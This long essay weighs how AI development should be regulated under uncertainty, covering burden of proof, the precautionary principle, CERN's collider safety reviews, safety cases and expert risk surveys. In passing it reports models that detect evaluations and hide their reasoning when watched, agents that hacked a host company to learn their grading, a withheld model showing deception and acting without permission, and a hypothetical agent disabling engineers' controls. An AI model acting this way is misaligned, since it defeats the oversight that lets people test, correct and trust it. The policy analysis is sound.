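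Narayanan's position changed further in September 2026, after Anthropic published figures on how much of its research its AI model Claude leads. He wrote that the figures did not suggest that superintelligence was close, but that people could lose control if AI systems improved themselves in a closed loop without human involvement. He called this process arguably a "more important and tractable target for regulation" than the amount of computing power or the level of harm. A year earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had argued in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, and that this would hold even if AI began to improve itself. Regulating the loop would mean restricting development before any harm had occurred.

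He did not say what the regulation should require, and the authors still list the 2024 argument among their foundational essays. The two positions may be compatible, because a rule that keeps people in charge of AI research prevents little that anybody wants to do and so needs less evidence than a ban on new models. *Iron Makes Iron*, a 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee, makes a similar distinction. It warns that fear of self-improvement may lead to bans on progress in fields such as biomedicine, but it supports laws that would stop companies from handing control of AI development to AI. Neither writer offers a probability, and both seem to think the danger of giving up control is plain enough without one.

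### Permit first and correct later

The best-known defence of permissionless innovation is the American policy analyst Adam Thierer's book *Permissionless Innovation*, first published in 2014. Thierer would allow inventions by default unless someone makes a compelling case that they will do serious harm to society, so a catastrophic risk from AI could in principle justify an exception.

Thierer worries that governments that plan for the worst case will keep the best case from happening. His main example is the internet. In 1997 the Clinton administration adopted a policy of letting private companies lead in electronic commerce and avoiding undue restrictions on them. Americans could open an online shop or a search engine without official permission, and Thierer credits this freedom for much of what followed. If someone used the internet to cheat or injure people, the courts and consumer-protection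 agencies could step in afterwards.

Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay gives examples of restrictions that would probably have been mistakes. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalized distributing any bomb-making information on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower law against knowingly helping a crime with such instructions. The American government also restricted exports of encryption software, and investigated a programmer for releasing some, because it feared criminals would hide their messages. Courts and officials later rolled those restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

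In the encryption case, criminals did gain from the software, as the officials predicted, but everyone else gained far more. An official who considered only the misuse would have reached the wrong conclusion.

But the authors' history is less one-sided than Thierer's. They recall when fifteen-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites, and concede that government action on cybersecurity might plausibly have reduced the damage. They note that Americans accepted more government surveillance after terrorists began to use dynamite.

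Narayanan and Kapoor say that no past event is similar enough to an AI catastrophe to tell anyone how likely one is. If so, the history of past technologies cannot show that one is unlikely either. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this would make AI like earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they assume AI is like earlier technologies until specific evidence counts against it. That assumption is reasonable for predicting how fast offices will adopt chatbots, but it is a weaker basis for confidence that AI will not cause extinction, because people survived every technology in the historical record.

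### What uncertainty does to claims of safety

Narayanan and Kapoor had said that restrictions on AI development were unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader of the 2024 essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate that risk, and whether uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them.

Defenders of a presumption of liberty can answer part of the objection. The presumption is a rule for what the state should do when nobody knows whether AI is safe, so they don't have to show that it is, just as an accused person doesn't have to prove his innocence. But the claim that restrictions would backfire is a prediction, and the presumption doesn't support it. The authors later argued, for example, that if restrictions left only a few companies with powerful models, many services would depend on the same model, and an attacker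 who found one flaw could exploit them all. That is plausible, and computer worms have spread through widely used software this way. But it is still an argument from analogy, of the kind the authors reject when somebody uses it to predict extinction.

Companies have the same difficulty when they say that a model is safe. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it. When they told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. According to Rodriguez, who favours slowing AI development, the testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Under the presumption of liberty, OpenAI was entitled to do so unless somebody could show that Astra was dangerous. That is harder to show when a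 model can recognise tests, so the company benefits from weak tests.

People can also correct a harm afterwards only if they survive it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit at the start of their 2024 essay that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late. They reply that problems should appear early, while the stakes are low. They imagine a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, they argue, its owner will shut it down and its maker will redesign it long before anyone puts such a system in charge of something important.

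Recent events partly support this. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. This was a serious failure, but everyone involved survived and could study it. If the worst disasters always follow smaller ones of the same kind, a state that reacts quickly has time to wait.

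Early trials may not always reveal a dangerous system. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after nine successful launches. Those successes made it easier for engineers to neglect warnings. A system that steals paperclips reveals its fault, but one that behaves well whenever it detects a test might pass every trial until it controls something important. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that people can look for it by examining the inside of the system. Whether that works well enough is a technical question, and deciding who bears the burden of proof won't answer it.

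### When the company holds the evidence

Casper and his co-authors mainly criticize the standard of proof. They agree that governments need evidence, but argue that governments that require strong evidence before doing anything may never get it, because much of it belongs to the companies.

In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. According to Casper and colleagues, Microsoft fixed the faults but never published a report explaining what caused them. It had no commercial reason to publish one. Lawyers advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because an opponent could use the documents in court. A company that never investigates a danger therefore has less to fear than one that investigates and records what it finds.

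In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published a report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Salvaggio (2026) writes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the report and then redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, on the ground that it might help competitors. That concern may well be valid, but some readers then criticised the report for lacking rigour, which *Iron Makes Iron* attributes in large part to the redactions. Under a presumption of liberty, weak evidence of danger counts in a company's favour, even when the company itself has weakened the evidence.

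Casper and his co-authors also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tactics of tobacco companies, which funded doubtful science and told governments that it was too early to act. They report that a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had seventeen authors, five of whom had ties to AI companies that the article did not disclose. The ties were worth disclosing, but they do not make the article wrong. People remember tobacco because the danger was real, just as Kapoor and Narayanan remember encryption because the fears were exaggerated, so neither case shows which of the two AI resembles.

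The better part of their argument is a distinction between two kinds of law. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they do it, like a rule about nutrition labels. The paper accepts that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation. It argues that ignorance is a reason not to postpone process regulation, because such rules are meant to reduce ignorance. The paper lists fifteen measures, including duties to register powerful models with the government and to report serious incidents, risk assessments by independent experts, and protection for whistleblowers.

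The presumption against restriction also applies to a duty to report, but such a duty, like Mill's register of poison sales, needs little justification. The better-known objection is that reports will lead to heavier rules. Casper and his co-authors reply that if this happens, it will be because the information persuaded legislators, but officials can also misread reports or use them as a pretext. Even so, anyone who insists that the state prove its case cannot fairly object to its collecting evidence.

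### Policies worth having at any level of risk

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with much of this. In a 2025 essay, they support transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. More generally, they favour what they call resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. For example, hospitals and power grid operators could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers find them. Companies that make DNA to order could check what their customers are buying.

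These policies avoid the dispute about probability because they are useful even if the risk from AI is zero. Suppose screening DNA orders costs $50 million a year and prevents an expected 20 deaths a year from attacks that don't involve AI. If the state values a life at $10 million, the screening is worth $200 million a year, four times its cost. Any protection against AI-assisted attacks is an additional benefit, which the state doesn't need to estimate to justify the screening. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, similarly argue that some policies would reduce AI risk without meaningfully affecting innovation.

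This is the most persuasive part of the case, though Narayanan and Kapoor do not always keep to it. They say policymakers should prefer policies that do no harm if their assumptions turn out to be wrong. Yet they also recommend that governments cautiously promote competition through open releases, which let anyone download a model, while admitting that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops unexpectedly. But no government can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it, so people might greatly regret this policy.

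The reader who asked about uncertainty wanted policies that would also be good enough if the risk were high. A reporting duty and a screening programme would still help then, but might not help enough. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance that someone will use a model to start a pandemic, and screening and better hospitals together cut this to 1 in 40. These measures are worthwhile at any level of risk, but the state still has to decide whether the company may release the model.

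## The burden lies on those who create the risk

Under a presumption of liberty, a company may release its model unless someone can show that the model is dangerous. If the company is wrong to release it, other people may die. Many writers therefore want to reverse the presumption, so that whoever creates a risk must show that it is acceptable, and must hold back if the evidence is inconclusive. Much of the case for this reversal comes from Mill's own principle, though it may seem to conflict with his views.

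### Whose liberty the presumption protects

In chapter V of *On Liberty*, Mill writes that people do not have to answer to society for conduct that concerns only their own interests, but that for conduct that damages the interests of others, "the individual is accountable". A man who picks wild mushrooms and eats them alone owes nobody an explanation, but if he puts them in the soup at a village fair, the villagers are entitled to ask how he knows they are safe. Saying that nobody has proved them poisonous would not answer the question.

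The villagers have liberty to lose too, since death would end it. When a state lets a company release a dangerous model, it protects the company's freedom but may reduce everybody else's. A general preference for liberty doesn't settle which side the state should favour. The burden should fall on the company because it chose to create the risk, expects to profit from it and knows the model better than anyone else.

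Mill's text does not quite require people who create a risk to prove beforehand that they will do no harm. They can instead be held accountable for any damage afterwards, which is how the law treats most people who light a bonfire or keep a dog. But nobody would be left to hold an AI company accountable after human extinction, so the company must explain how it has dealt with that danger beforehand.

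The argument is stronger when the people at risk have not consented. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023), in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, discuss a version by the philosophers Petrenko and McArthur. In their version, a man may play Russian roulette with his own life if he thinks the game is worth it, but not with the life of someone who has not agreed, even if the chance of killing her is one in many millions, and no matter how much anybody would gain.

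Taken literally, a rule against imposing risks on people without their consent would forbid driving. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar conclude that imposing such risks is always morally wrong, but that a government may balance this duty against other goals, such as cheap transport. This position is awkward because it treats all driving as a wrong that the government permits. It seems simpler to say that people who impose risks without consent owe a justification, and that motorists collectively have one.

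No company could get the consent of everyone it endangers. In practice, legislatures accept risks on the public's behalf when they set speed limits or license power stations, so the company would have to persuade a public authority instead. This works less well across borders. Congress can accept a risk for Americans, but a Kenyan farmer who might die in a resulting pandemic has no vote in American elections.

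### Weak and strong precaution

Governments have tried to turn this concern into a rule, the precautionary principle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, they did so partly out of regret over hazards such as asbestos. Regulators disregarded early warnings because nobody had proved that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time somebody did, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

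The weak version of the precautionary principle holds only that uncertainty is no excuse for delay. Governments adopted it at the 1992 Rio conference on the environment, agreeing that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment.

The strong version of the precautionary principle shifts the burden of proof. In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists from the United States, Canada and Europe met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and issued a statement that puts the burden on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public".

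Suppose experiments give conflicting results on whether a new model would help novices make a pathogen. Under the Rio wording, a regulator may not delay a restriction just because scientists disagree, but it still has to explain why the restriction's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Under the Wingspread wording, the company has to explain why the model is safe, which it cannot do if the experiments are inconclusive. A presumption of liberty is compatible with the Rio wording but not with the Wingspread wording.

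Even the Wingspread statement doesn't specify how much the company must prove. A company that bears the burden of proof has an easy task if it must show only that its model is more likely than not to be harmless, and an impossible one if it must rule out every conceivable disaster. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar note that versions of the precautionary principle also differ over what kind of evidence counts, how serious the harm must be and how forceful the precautions should be.

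### Does international law already require states to act?

The legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that states already have a duty to regulate AI. They say that scientists disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction but generally accept that the probability is above zero. In their view, the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and now covers threats to humanity's existence as well as threats to the environment. Human rights law also protects the right to life, which requires a state to protect people from some dangers as well as not to kill them. They conclude that a state may not leave the danger from AI unregulated merely because it is uncertain.

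A government could dispute several steps. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact legal scope. When the World Trade Organization's appeal body ruled on Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef in 1998, it declined to decide whether precaution was a general principle of international law.

The weak principle also does not by itself establish the duty that the three scholars want to derive from it. It rules out uncertainty as a reason for delay, but a state may have another reason not to act. For example, it may think the available laws would not work.

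The right to life helps fill the gap, although the case law is mixed. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), which concerned a killing the police had failed to prevent, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities should have known of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person. An AI catastrophe some years away would not meet that test. But in *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), the same court held Turkey responsible after methane exploded at a rubbish tip and killed 39 people living nearby. The court held that states must regulate dangerous activities, and it did not ask which residents were in danger. *Öneryıldız* is much closer to the AI case, but methane was a well-understood hazard, and experts had warned the authorities about it two years before the explosion.

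The argument is least convincing when it relies on a probability above zero. Hardly anything has a probability of exactly zero, so the same premise would support a law against ignoring Pascal's mugger. The argument needs a credible account of how the catastrophe would happen. Even if it succeeds, it places a duty on states and does not settle what a company must prove. A state might try to fulfil the duty by paying for research and stockpiling vaccines.

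### The machine that might have destroyed the Earth

Physicists have already had to respond to the claim that an experiment might kill everyone. In 2008 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was about to start the Large Hadron Collider, which smashes protons together at almost the speed of light. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes three disasters that people feared. A collision might create a black hole that swallowed the planet. It might create a speck of "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary atoms into more of itself. Or it might shift empty space into a lower-energy state, and the change would spread at the speed of light and leave nothing alive.

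CERN had physicists review these dangers in 2003 and again in 2008. Most of the physicists who wrote the second review worked at CERN, though a committee of outside scientists endorsed it. The reviewers' main argument was that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars, many of them with more energy than the collider can produce, and have not destroyed them.

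This argument has a gap, because anything a cosmic ray creates would move so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, whereas a head-on collision at CERN might create something slow enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed the gap with three arguments. Several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If those theories are wrong, the black holes would probably keep an electric charge, and charged ones from cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago. If that is wrong too, any black hole able to destroy the Earth quickly would also destroy white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop the fast ones made by cosmic rays, yet astronomers can see that these stars survive for a very long time.

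Opponents of the collider went to court and lost. In Hawaii, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the American government, which had helped pay for the machine. A judge dismissed the case in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction. An appeal court upheld the dismissal in 2010 because a speculative fear of future harm did not entitle Wagner to sue. That year Germany's Constitutional Court also turned away a woman who wanted the German government to try to stop the experiments. It held that she had to explain how the collider could cause the harm she feared, however great that harm was, and that a general distrust of the laws of physics was not enough.

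Both courts put the burden on the people who feared the collider, and neither ruled that it was safe. Yet CERN had in effect accepted a burden of its own by publishing a safety argument that other physicists could check.

### When the safety argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues thought that CERN had not yet done enough. A safety report gives the chance of disaster if its own argument is sound, but the argument might contain a mistake, so the full chance has two parts:

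P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report calculates the risk of a disaster as 1 in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader puts the chance of a serious flaw at 1 in 1,000, and the chance of disaster if there is a flaw at 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of 1 in a million, which makes the total about a thousand times the calculated risk. For the 6.5 billion people alive in 2008, expected deaths rise from about 6.5 to about 6,500.

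Retraction rates give some evidence of the chance of a flaw. One statistical study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Careful people make mistakes too. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin underestimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity helps to keep it hot. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

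An American collider called RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed an error in the argument for its safety. The argument took the Earth's survival as evidence that natural collisions are harmless. But even if such collisions often destroyed planets, anyone left to consider the question would be on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the mistake and still put the risk below 1 in a trillion a year, so the conclusion was apparently right even though the argument was flawed, as often happens.

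Ord and colleagues asked what it would take to justify running the Large Hadron Collider. Suppose the world would accept 1,000 expected deaths for the physics, and the chance of a flaw in the safety argument was as low as 1 in 10,000. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below about 0.15%. They thought it would be overly bold to assume such a low figure without an argument. A physicist could answer that the figure is easy to accept, since a mistake in a proof that something is harmless does not make it dangerous. Giddings and Mangano's argument also helps because it has several fairly independent layers, which would have to fail together.

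The burden should fall on those who act only after somebody has described a way in which the harm could come about. Otherwise the formula would seem to forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues argue that with no plausible way for the pencil to do this, the world is just as likely to end if nobody drops it, so the two risks cancel out.

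### How AI differs from the collider

CERN could cite billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions as evidence that its own particle collisions were safe. AI developers have no comparable natural record. They also lack a well-tested theory of what their systems will do, whereas CERN's physicists had several. Some AI models can also recognise a test and might behave differently during it, a problem that does not arise with protons.

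*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) plays down one of these differences. It compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers warned of danger without large statistical trials. It argues that people managing risks often have to work with rough and contested estimates, and adds that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

The flawed-argument formula adds little to high estimates of risk. If someone already believes that the risk is 10%, allowing for error might move the figure only to 10.001%. The formula matters when a developer claims that the risk is tiny. Suppose a company argues that its model has a 1 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. If there is a 1 in 10 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe if it is, the real risk is about 1 in 1,000. A company that wants anyone to believe the 1 in a million figure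 has to make its argument less likely to fail.

### What a developer would have to show

Engineers in dangerous industries already have a method for meeting this burden, the safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to the most advanced AI systems and takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk.

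Suppose a company wants an AI agent to run a power station. In its safety case, the company might claim that the agent will not cause a long blackout, and support this with three further claims: the agent has no tendency to lock out the engineers, the engineers would notice if it tried, and they could switch to manual control. The company would supply evidence for each, such as test results, records of drills and an inspection of the switches.

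If each of three safeguards has a 1 in 100 chance of failing and the failures are independent, all three fail together 1 time in a million. But a capable agent that wanted to lock out the engineers might also hide its intentions and disable the switches. If the chance of that is 1 in 1,000, the total risk is about 1 in 1,000, however well each safeguard did in its own test. A critic of the safety case should therefore look hardest for a single cause that could defeat every safeguard.

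OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, accepts a version of this burden. The company wrote that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that AI developers will struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

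The guidelines require someone from another team to look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissenting report, which the training team must answer, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article. Any senior leader reviewing the case can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority safety alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use or release of a finished model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and from there to the public.

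These constraints are real, but OpenAI's own staff decide whether the company has met them. OpenAI has brought in four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers' safeguards, whether tough tests can provoke them to try, whether they have tried during internal use, and whether anyone would detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Claims about these matters are specific enough to be proven false. But thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave confidential evidence out of its published reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. He thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

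David Robinson, who used to lead the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, complains in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* that AI companies lack the layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning that protect a nuclear plant from one person's error.

OpenAI's treatment of two models shows why it matters who decides. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* recounts that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found more deception than in the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, and a tendency to push ahead without permission. These results were evidence of a fault, which a company has reason to act on even under a presumption of liberty. If OpenAI had really borne the burden of proof, it could not have released GPT-6 Astra, since outside testers reportedly could not tell whether that model was safe.

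Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that companies show they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed level of capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they did not specify how this would be enforced or what role governments would play. Without an outside judge, a company could always accept its own argument that its safeguards are adequate.

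### Sunstein's objection

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strong precaution forbids regulation as well as innovation, because both carry risks. If a poor country bans a pesticide, for example, more of its people may catch malaria. If a state blocks an AI model that would have discovered a malaria drug, people may die without it. Nobody can prove that either blocking or releasing the model is safe, so a state that applied strong precaution consistently could do neither.

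One reply is that the burden falls on whoever introduces a new danger. The company would be adding a risk of pandemic, while the ban would leave patients no worse off than before. But a state that bans a model uses force to stop a willing company from supplying a willing patient, which is more than failing to help, and Mill would want a justification for that.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replies by limiting when precaution applies. He starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. This rule is too cautious for general use. Suppose one policy yields 7 units of welfare if things go well and 6 if they go badly, while another yields 15 or 5. Someone following maximin would choose the first policy even if the chance of things going badly were only 1 in 100, when the second would yield more than twice as much on average.

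Gardiner would use maximin only when people cannot estimate the probabilities, when the rejected options might have unacceptable outcomes, when the threat is realistic, and when people care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. Extinction is certainly unacceptable, and arguably nobody can estimate its probability. People dispute whether the threat is realistic. The condition about gains is harder to meet, because a woman with an incurable cancer cares a great deal about what AI might discover. Gardiner's rule fits a three-month delay to a model much better than a permanent ban, since a short delay sacrifices less.

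David Resnik's version of the precautionary principle requires only reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats. A measure that does more harm than it prevents is not reasonable, so Sunstein's objection no longer applies. But the principle now looks much like an ordinary weighing of risks and benefits, and it needs a separate rule to settle who must prove what.

Sunstein's objection also overlooks an asymmetry. A state can lift a ban next year if the model turns out to be safe, but nobody can reverse an extinction. The ban is also irreversible for patients who die during that year, so the asymmetry supports short delays for testing more than long ones. In 2005 Sunstein wanted governments to drop the precautionary principle and rely on estimates of probability, cost and benefit, but Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar note that by 2021 he accepted that the principle had a role.

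### Proving a negative

A developer cannot prove that its model will never hurt anyone, and no sensible law demands such proof. A drug company tests a new medicine on volunteers, reports the results, and asks a regulator to judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks. It doesn't have to prove that the medicine will never kill a patient. An AI company could likewise offer evidence for a limited claim, such as that its model gives novices little help with pathogens. It could ask one group of novices to plan harmless laboratory work with the model and another to do so with textbooks, then compare the results.

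The complaint is stronger for the most capable systems. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, good results prove little, and its developer may be unable to produce any evidence of safety. In September 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, OpenAI said that the industry had not solved alignment (making models act as people intend) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". A strict burden of proof could then stop such systems until somebody invents better tests. That is a heavy restriction, but the developer's inability to check the system is also a reason for other people to fear it, just as an engineer's inability to check a new kind of bridge would be a reason to keep it closed.

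The burden of proof can also protect wealthy companies from competition. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar report that firms have appealed to precaution to get rid of competitors who could not afford to show that their products were harmless. OpenAI can pay for a long safety case more easily than a laboratory with ten employees can. The law could reduce this problem by basing the required proof on what the model can do rather than on who built it, though a small laboratory with a very capable model would still face the full cost.

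The German court's ruling on the collider suggests a fairer way to divide the burden of proof. Whoever wants to restrict a type of model should first have to explain, with some evidence, how it could cause a catastrophe. The developer should then have to show that the danger is acceptably small. This would apply to a company whose model can plan a laboratory experiment, but not to one whose model only recommends films, unless someone could explain how that model might cause a catastrophe.

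## How likely the harms are and how good the evidence is

If critics must first explain, with some evidence, how a model could cause a catastrophe, their case depends heavily on the evidence available. Researchers have asked thousands of people to estimate the danger from AI. These surveys cover the worst catastrophes but rest mostly on personal judgment. Other evidence is firmer but concerns smaller harms. It includes a laboratory trial with novices, worrying results that companies have published from tests of their own models, and an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents broke into another company's computers although nobody had told them to.

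### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, 1,321 of whom estimated how likely further progress in AI was to wipe out humanity or permanently and severely disempower it. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very high estimates.

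The question gave no date, so a researcher who feared disaster by 2040 and one who feared it only by 2400 could both answer 5%, though they would give a legislator very different advice. The question also combined two outcomes, extinction and permanent disempowerment. If machines took over all government but kept people alive and comfortable, humanity might count as permanently disempowered even though no one had died. Multiplying 5% by eight billion therefore doesn't give the expected number of deaths.

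*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also separates extinction from the collapse of civilisation. Extinction means that no human being is left alive, so a catastrophe that killed billions but left survivors would not count. People live all over the world, and some depend little on power grids or supermarkets. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain how those people would die too. A follower of Mill can justify a restriction without that explanation, since the deaths of five billion people would be enough harm, but the explanation matters to anyone whose case depends on extinction being especially bad.

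Answers also vary with the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers' median date for the "full automation of labor" differed by more than 69 years from their median date for human-level performance in most professions. Those questions were about timing, but answers to a question about extinction could be just as sensitive to wording.

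The estimates also depend on who answers. Before a public event at Harvard began, its audience gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a slightly altered version of Grace's question. They had chosen to attend, so they were probably more worried than most people. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) reported the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the same survey question. Language models learn largely from what people have written, so their 10% adds little independent evidence.

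Some individual researchers give much higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. A legislator can't tell from Williams's figure how much any particular law would help.

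### Where the 0.38% estimate came from

The commenter who worked out a price for Nate Soares's apocalypse insurance used a 0.38% chance of disaster by 2100. The figure comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, counts 169 participants, of whom 89 were experts and 80 were "superforecasters". The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes superforecasters as people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

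The participants debated in teams and competed for cash prizes. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to similar answers, but in most risk categories their answers still differed. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median expert gave 3%.

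Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions about AI progress now have answers. Superforecasters gave the advances that later happened an average probability of 9.7%, while experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups made their forecasts before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

This is a reason to suspect that 0.38% is too low, but people who misjudge how fast AI will improve can still be right about how dangerous it will be. Suppose a forecaster reached 0.38% by giving a 10% chance that somebody builds a very powerful system this century, and a 3.8% chance of extinction if they do. If she now puts the chance of somebody building it at 50%, her estimate rises to 1.9%. But if she also thinks recent advances have taught developers how to control such systems, her estimate might not rise at all.

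Nobody will ever be able to check the extinction forecasts properly. If humanity dies out, no one will be left to check them. Survival to 2100 would hardly favour the superforecasters over someone who put the risk of extinction at 3%, because that person also thought survival was 97% likely.

### Experts on catastrophe by 2030

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked about smaller disasters over a shorter period. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. Between September and November 2025 they questioned 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. For each risk, the experts who knew the subject divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each was in the next five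 years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

On average, the experts gave a 21% chance of catastrophe from people using AI for weapons or cyberattacks if governments and companies add no new safeguards. They gave 21.5% for "dangerous capabilities", a broader category that also covers accidents and systems acting against human aims. Both figures fell to 12% when the experts assumed pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Without new safeguards, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Even with new safeguards, they gave every risk at least a 5% chance.

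It would be wrong to combine these figures as though the risks were independent, because the categories overlap. The same engineered epidemic could count under several of them. Eighteen independent 10% risks would give about an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, but Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not estimate the combined risk.

No one can convert the figures into expected deaths either, because both $100 billion in damage and a million deaths count as a catastrophe. If a state values a life at $10 million, $100 billion is worth 10,000 lives, a hundredth of a million. An expert who gave cyberattacks a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe may have been picturing ruined businesses and no deaths.

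The averages may also hide disagreement. If nine experts say 1% and one says 91%, their mean is 10%, although none of them believes anything close to that. The experts disagreed most about the likelihood of the catastrophic outcomes. They may also have been more worried than other experts, because they specialised in AI risk, some had put themselves forward, and they rated only the risks they knew about. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

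The main estimates concern different events over different periods:

| Who answered, and when | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
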